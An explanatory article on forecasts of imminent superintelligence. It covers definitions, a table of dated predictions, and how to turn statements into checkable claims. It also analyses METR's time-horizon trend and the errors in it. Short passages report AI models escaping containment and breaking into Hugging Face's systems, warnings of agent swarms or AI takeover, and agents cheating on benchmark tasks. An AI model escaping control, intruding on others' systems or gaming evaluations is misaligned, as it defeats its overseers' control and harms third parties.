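# Predictions of imminent superintelligence and their role in the AI industry

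## What is predicted, by whom, and how to read the statements

Predictions of imminent superintelligence are forecasts that AI far beyond human ability will arrive within months or a few years. The heads of the largest AI companies make them, as do a growing number of outside researchers and forecasters. Many of them add that the outcome could be extraordinary abundance or human extinction. Critics say these claims serve the companies by attracting money, helping them shape regulation and drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes.

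The predictions cover different developments. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the outlook behind them into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress. The second is that this speed-up will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. A person can accept the first claim and reject the third, so a date predicted for one claim does not apply to the others.

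### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary enough to move forecasts by years. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which sets the bar at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test" for it, which is a much higher bar than doing most paid work. In earlier talks, he described the test as training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

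On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Seven weeks later Hassabis was still putting AGI two or three years away. Both men know what the best models can do, so much of the difference must come from what they mean by AGI. Brockman more or less conceded this in remarks collected by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and noted that it no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh on Hassabis, who at least offers a test, but readers can learn very little from a prediction of "AGI by 2028" that doesn't define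 the term.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, uses nearly those words. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the term more loosely. In late 2025 he told the newspaper Die Welt that in a couple of years AI might make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, and that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2026). In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians since 1859. Superintelligence has therefore arguably begun by Altman's standard, though not by the stricter one.

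Transformative AI is AI of any design that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, a prediction of when transformative AI will arrive depends on both how capable the technology is and how quickly firms and governments adopt it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this makes progress very rapid, the result is called an intelligence explosion. "Singularity" is an older and vaguer word for the point past which AI outruns human understanding and control. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, ideally with a probability for each year instead of a single date. A short timeline puts substantial probability on superintelligence or transformative AI arriving within about five years.

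The core idea dates from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it. People who took this prospect seriously later founded the companies now making the predictions. Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, and Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI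 staff founded Anthropic in 2021. All three companies already expected AGI well before they had products to sell.

### The forecasts current in late 2026

Amodei's most specific recent warning is about something narrower than superintelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped containment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaves as badly as those models did could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He also writes that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

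The 2027 date usually associated with Amodei comes from older statements. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning roughly systems at the level of Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the safety group Redwood Research, examines that prediction in detail.

Altman has moved closer to predicting imminent superintelligence, but without naming a year. Around 1 September 2026 he told an interviewer that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to superintelligence, and "Now I think it may happen." Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes the remark with some scorn. On the a16z podcast of 6 December, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is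 near*, reports that he could not confidently predict what would happen by 2029 and did not offer that year as a deadline. He was also not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go. OpenAI does have one dated goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which TechCentral.ie describes as an internal target. The target has no stated probability of success, though people often repeat it as if it did.

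Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, made three different predictions in three months. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports his July prediction that AI might surpass human intelligence by about 2031. On 31 August, his prediction covered everything digital by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports his September prediction, which covered every field by the end of 2027 or 2028. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) takes Hassabis's forecast from an interview with The Wall Street Journal's magazine.

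Outside the companies, the most detailed short timeline is the AI Futures Project's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones of their own. A Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AIs than have the best human researchers in the world and no AIs. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. (Their modelling belongs to a later section.)

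Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Forbes Australia covered in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a longer timeline in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

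| Speaker and date | Wording or substance | Milestone | Probability | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025, still open | "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | near AGI, on a high definition | "we expect" | none stated | Redwood Research |
| Amodei, September 2026 | in 6–12 months an agent swarm could take over the internet | a harmful capability | "could" | misbehaviour as bad as in the July incident | Amodei |
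| Altman, September 2026 | a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence" | superintelligence, no date | "may happen" | none stated | Marcus |
| Altman, 6 December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | singularity, no threshold or date | none | none stated; he wants limits | Sanders |
| OpenAI, current target | automated AI researcher by March 2028 | automation of AI research | none, being a target | none stated | TechCentral.ie |
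| Musk, 31 August 2026 | "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | close to superintelligence, minus physical work | a flat "will" | none stated | Marcus |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI outperforms humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 | close to superintelligence | "could", in the report | none reported | Mehta |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI by 2028, perhaps 2029 | human-level cognition across the board | "could", in the report | none reported | 24matins |
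| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | "at some point in 2027" | Superhuman AI Researcher | "likely" | no substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | before 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% | no substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | a consequence, not a capability | "high risk" | none reported | Forbes Australia |
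| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI equals the best AI researchers within a couple of years, the best experts in every field by 2030 | AGI on a high definition | none | none reported | Patel |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | an intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029; full automation around 2040 | superintelligence; full automation | about 20% for the first; 2040 is a median | none reported | Patel |

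In the table, only the AI Futures Project and Erdil give numerical probabilities; the company heads give none. The "long" end of the table is also close to the short one. Erdil, included as the sceptic, still puts about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion within roughly two years, which many people would call a short timeline. The AI Futures Project puts something like 50% on a slightly different milestone and deadline, so it would be a mistake to read their disagreement as one between believers and deniers.

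### Turning a statement into a checkable claim

Start from the speaker's own words and their original date. This sounds too obvious to mention, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on Altman carries the date 21 June 2026 and is a version of a story from September 2025, about an interview from that autumn. Anyone who took it for Altman's view in mid-2026 would be most of a year out. With the words in hand, there are five things to settle:

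1. Which milestone does the speaker mean, in terms a stranger could apply?
2. What probability does the speaker give it?
3. If there is a single date, is it the median or the most likely year?
4. What has to hold for the forecast to apply at all?
5. What observation would settle it, and when?

Most public statements are vague about probability. "Could" is compatible with both 5% and 60%. Redwood Research had this problem when interpreting Anthropic's statements. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but not everything the company and Amodei have said is as firm. If a speaker never gives a number, it is more honest to write down a range and note that it is the reader's own estimate.

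Reading these forecasts correctly requires distinguishing the median arrival date from the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability. For AI forecasts the two usually differ, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades. A hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2026 might give 8% to that year, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 7% to 2030 and the remaining 40% to everything later. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival is 28% by the end of 2027, 43% by the end of 2028 and 53% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. This forecaster can truthfully say both "my most likely year is 2027" and "there is a 72% chance it won't have happened by the end of 2027".

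Conditions do similar damage when they drop out. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same group's August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), held only if development went as fast as is technically feasible. The unconditional probability is an average over both cases:

P(arrival) = P(arrival | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(arrival | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

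Suppose the forecast is 50% with no slowdown and 10% with one, and a reader thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The reader's overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 38%. A slowdown is a real possibility, since Amodei is publicly calling for one and the AI Futures Project itself wants a pause. If the companies do slow down substantially and 2027 passes without the predicted event, the forecast conditional on no slowdown will be untested, and a fair scorer has to count it neither for nor against the forecaster.

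Redwood Research's late-2025 post on Anthropic's prediction is a good model of how to say what would settle a forecast. Its author expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. By early 2027, the author instead expected AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the companies and to complete, more often than not, tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. Readers can therefore look for specific progress short of total success. The post also warned that some kinds of automation are hard to judge, and that a verdict could be late if companies keep their strongest systems to themselves.

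### Musk's statement of 31 August 2026

In a reply on X to Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, Musk wrote that AI "will be able to do anything digital", which excludes anything that requires "shaping atoms", and would do it "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". Marcus reproduces the post.

The milestone is stricter than it looks. "Anything" allows no exceptions, so the statement would be false if people still did better at a single digital task. "Superhuman" must mean better than some human, and if it means better than the best one, the claim amounts to superintelligence for all work done on a computer. Only "able to" softens the claim, because it requires the capability but not its adoption. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) paraphrases the claim more weakly, saying AI will "match or exceed" human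 abilities in "nearly all" categories of digital work. An AI as good as a competent professional in nineteen categories out of twenty would satisfy this paraphrase but not the post. The headline keeps the strong wording, so readers could take either claim from the article.

The post makes its prediction without hedges or conditions, so its "will" has to be read as a probability of roughly 95% or more, and the end of 2027 as a deadline rather than a median or most likely year. The full claim is that there is at least a 95% probability that, whatever companies and governments do in the meantime, an AI system will exist by 31 December 2027 that outperforms the best human specialists at every task a person can do on a computer.

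Nobody can test every task, so a test needs a list of tasks, which someone without a stake in the result should fix in advance. Marcus suggests including tasks such as writing prizeworthy novels and giving answers with nothing made up. Independent testers would need access to the system, because otherwise a company could cite an unreleased model that nobody can check. It would be sensible to record separate results for Musk's literal claim and the newspaper's softer version. If AI beats the specialists at 95 tasks out of 100 in December 2027, the literal claim is false, but anyone who ignored it would have made a worse mistake than anyone who believed it. Musk has not agreed to any such terms. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on this prediction and on a similar one from 2024 (which a later section scores), and got no answer either time.

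The AI Futures Project's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI has the same deadline as Musk's prediction and almost the same content. It claims slightly less, because it covers "virtually all" tasks rather than "anything" and assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. These forecasters are among the most bullish, yet they put the probability at 35–65%. Even someone who accepts their outlook should think Musk is far too confident.

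### AI 2027 and its year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) tells a month-by-month story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The stated aim was predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* were more spread out than its title suggests, though most readers took the title as a predicted date. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s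 or in the early 2030s. Alexander advised reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", which means about a one in five chance that events would move that fast or faster.

The story's details need the same care. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on the research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the big matters, then had to fill in specifics they knew to be improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AIs end up with in the story. A scenario built this way is almost certain to get something wrong, even if every choice was the best single guess available. So a wrong detail is little evidence that the dates are wrong, and the rest of the story could hold up even if they are.

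The trouble began in December 2025, when the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one had. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom, and the Irish Examiner reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", with superintelligence in 2034.

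AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* responded in January 2026 to articles about the group's forecasts. Some had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027, which they never were. Several compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure, either Kokotajlo's new median or the date the model gives when every input is set to its median value. (That date can differ noticeably from the median forecast, which is the middle result of many model runs over the whole range of inputs.) Several also attributed to Kokotajlo the dates on the project's website, which by default showed the model with Lifland's more cautious inputs.

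Comparing medians with medians gives a plainer story. These are the dates by which each man gave AGI a 50% chance, with AGI meaning roughly the Top-Expert-Dominating AI of the table above:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

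The forecasts lengthened by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. The newspapers were right about the direction but wrong about the starting point. TechCentral.ie dated a similar milestone to 2027, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 in April 2025. The authors are partly to blame. They chose the title, they did not add the note explaining that 2027 was only their most likely year until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and they admit that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

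By November 2026 the shift in the forecasts had reversed, mostly because of an outside estimate that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues' new forecast is considerably stronger than their 2025 position, although its subtitle, which includes the words "in 2027 After All", could suggest a return to it. In 2025 the group considered 2027 the most likely year but gave it less than even odds. Now all the authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows down. The forecast is also hard for outsiders to check, because the definition depends on which staff a company would rather keep, and people inside the company will know first.

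## Extrapolating from the length of tasks that AI can complete

Many arguments for short timelines start from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It shows METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled human. That length has been doubling every few months. If the doubling continues, it is simple to calculate when AI will handle tasks that take a person a month or a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

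### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR keeps its results and describes its method on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR starts with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, so one very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.) For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates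 from experts or from its own quality checks.

An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written like this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the chance is 80%, is h / 4^(1/b). If b is 0.86, a value chosen here for illustration, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds half the time at ten-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time at two-hour tasks.

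A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours, not to how long the AI works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times reflect someone closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to a person who knows the project. Experienced staff would often need less time, so an eight-hour horizon represents less work than a professional normally does in a day.

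### How the doubling time fell

In a March 2025 paper, METR put the 50% horizon of the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. When METR announced the paper, it extrapolated that in under five years, AI agents would independently do a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. According to both versions, the trend may have sped up in 2024.

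The speed-up was easier to see by August 2025, when Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought progress might be even faster and reach an eight-hour horizon by that summer.

METR (2026) revised its task collection in January 2026, adding more long tasks, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old margins of error, but the trend through them was steeper. The post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together and three months for those from 2025 alone. These rates amount to roughly tenfold growth per year. The post attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had been scaling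 up this training from a small base and could not keep doing so for long, so the post forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new collection of tasks includes far longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, because timing several experts on tasks that last weeks is slow and expensive.

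### Turning the trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, one line of arithmetic gives the date at which it reaches any target:

date = start + doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours in March 2026. A human work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is almost exactly seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-year in 25 months, in spring 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it will take 49 months, until spring 2030. If the target is instead a month of work (167 hours), only 3.4 doublings remain, and the horizon will reach it in spring 2027 at the faster pace.

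The table counts a working week as 40 hours and dates that task length to September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released. Starting from METR's latest figure instead barely changes the faster dates.

| Target horizon (50% success) | From 16 hours in March 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, every 7 months | From 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | The same, every 7 months |
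|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (80 hours) | November 2026 | July 2027 | December 2026 | April 2027 |
| One month (167 hours) | March 2027 | March 2028 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | April 2028 | April 2030 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | October 2028 | March 2031 | November 2028 | November 2030 |

Going from 16 to 40 hours in about six months implies a doubling every four to five months, slightly slower than every 3.6 months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the difference may mean nothing.

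A forecast of when AI will automate a company's research depends as much on the length of benchmark task chosen as the threshold as on the assumed doubling time. METR's data cannot establish the right threshold, and nobody has ever observed it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much this choice can change a forecast. It predicts when AI companies will have an Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He may well have been right, but this was a change in his opinion of what the job requires, and it removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he was using.

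Other guesses about the target horizon already look doubtful. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that a horizon of about six months would probably be enough to make research inside AI companies about twice as fast. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR has since concluded that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, mostly because of AI. The best measured horizon at the time was about a week.

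The target could arguably be much lower. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project splits fairly well, and teams almost always divide work that would take one person years. Cotra suspects that many big software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs managing and others doing the pieces. At the faster pace, this lower target would move the date from May 2028 to the end of 2026.

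Cotra thinks dividing long projects into smaller tasks probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. She also allows that some tasks, such as a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture, might take a year and be hard to divide. Even so, AI agents had by then written an imperfect C compiler, a job that would take a person many weeks or months, though Cotra notes that it was unusually well specified. AI can evidently complete some tasks that would take a person far longer than a working week, and METR expects time horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

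The formula also assumes that the pace stays constant. METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a definite date, and the exponential fitted best for models up to March 2025. A curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part also looks exponential. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months for one more year after September 2026 and then returns to seven months, the one-year horizon arrives around January 2029 instead of May 2028. *AI 2027* instead assumed that growth would keep getting faster.

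### How wide the errors are

Doubling the starting estimate of the time horizon makes the predicted date one doubling time earlier, so errors in that estimate shift the date by months. These errors are large and have grown as the models have improved.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance each to a horizon below about 15 hours and one above about 40.

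In February, METR estimated the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, dates projected from the two ends are thirteen months apart, even if the pace and the target are exactly right. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough for the model. Only 19 of the tasks took humans more than eight hours, by METR's estimates, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours, where the first worked example starts, were unreliable.

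Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but by March she thought her January forecast was much too low. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The latest figure of about 40 hours is at the upper end of her January range and well under half of her revised guess. The year is not quite over and the measurement is rough, so it is too early to call the revision a mistake. But so far, the trend line with a modest adjustment has been about as accurate as the forecast she made after seeing an impressive new model.

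The doubling time is much more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst called ErnestScribbler recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace, if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others would be. Counting those people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

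Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's original trend, the best models crossed the easy stretch between roughly 2022 and late 2024, so part of the growth in those years required relatively little improvement in the models. The best models are now well past that stretch, so this objection applies less to the recent doublings.

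*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement in capability. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same step anywhere on a thermometer. A straight line on METR's chart is therefore consistent with progress in underlying ability that is speeding up or slowing down. This is a good reason not to infer "exponential intelligence" from the chart. It is less of a problem for a forecast about task length, provided the forecaster has an independent reason to think the target length matters.

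Even the choice between the 50% and 80% success thresholds can affect whether a new model appears to break the trend. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 stood out from the trend on the 50% chart but was close to it on the 80% chart. Noise may have inflated the 50% figure. A forecaster who followed the 80% series would have had less reason to be surprised in February.

### The gap between benchmarks and work inside the companies

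METR's tasks are tidier than most work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives figures for jobs that the company's researchers had assigned to its agents. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

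These figures suggest a 50% horizon of two to three hours on real research tasks, compared with about 40 hours on METR's collection. They also make an earlier OpenAI statement look less impressive. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports do not strictly conflict, because the September definition gives no success rate and allows for human direction, but it would have badly misled anyone who took "can carry out" to mean "usually succeeds without help".

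In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses this kind of comparison to criticize the forecasts in general. He compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with those he calculates from internal data at OpenAI and Google. To get the benchmark figures, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, into a METR horizon. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from internal data at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The curve in the original *AI 2027* overshoots the internal horizons by 111 times at OpenAI and 114 times at Google.

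Naam's figures imply that the real horizons behind these ratios are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, though Faisal reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. At both companies, the agents fail at one in five tasks that would take a person that long.

The 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, which take a year and a half at the current pace. If the gap between real work and the benchmark stays constant, it pushes the forecast dates back by that much but does not otherwise undermine the forecasts. For instance, starting the formula from a 2.5-hour horizon in October 2026 gives a one-year horizon in about September 2029, sixteen months later than the date based on the benchmark.

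Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the trend is of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do real research. But this covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's other figures suggest faster growth. On the illustrative curve from earlier, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, or doubled about every four months, close to METR's pace. This calculation is rough because the slope is borrowed and researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Both patterns could hold if agents are improving quickly at longer tasks while some persistent problem keeps them failing at short ones.

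Naam lists three replies to his critique, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert from. A better index could shrink the ratios, but the Epoch index would have to be wrong by five doublings to eliminate them, and the gap between 40 hours and two or three hours does not depend on the index.

A stronger reply concerns impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent for something that no one could do with the information or access provided. Such failures hardly affect a 50% horizon but can greatly shorten an 80% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On the illustrative curve, it can do this only for tasks up to about 1/25 as long as its 50% horizon on possible tasks, compared with 1/5 for an ordinary 80% horizon. If 20% or more are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. METR removes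 broken tasks from its collection, but nobody removes them from a researcher's daily requests, so part of Naam's ratio may reflect how people delegate. An employer would still care about that part, because real jobs include badly specified requests and good employees ask for clarification.

The remaining reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic has not published comparable data and, as Naam complains, had METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of the company. OpenAI's figures are currently the best public evidence about real research tasks, but they come from a single company that chose what to measure.

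METR itself warns on its page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it. For example, code might pass its automated tests even though a colleague would refuse to merge it because nobody could maintain it.

### Work that needs judgement

Some work can't be checked quickly. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not learn for a year whether it was a good one, and colleagues may disagree even then. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so it works best where a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof, though the proof can be extremely hard to find. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way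 and where the companies have concentrated their efforts.

In its November update, METR tried to measure how well AI does work that is hard to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the tests, drawing on MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs as possible additions to their own work and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

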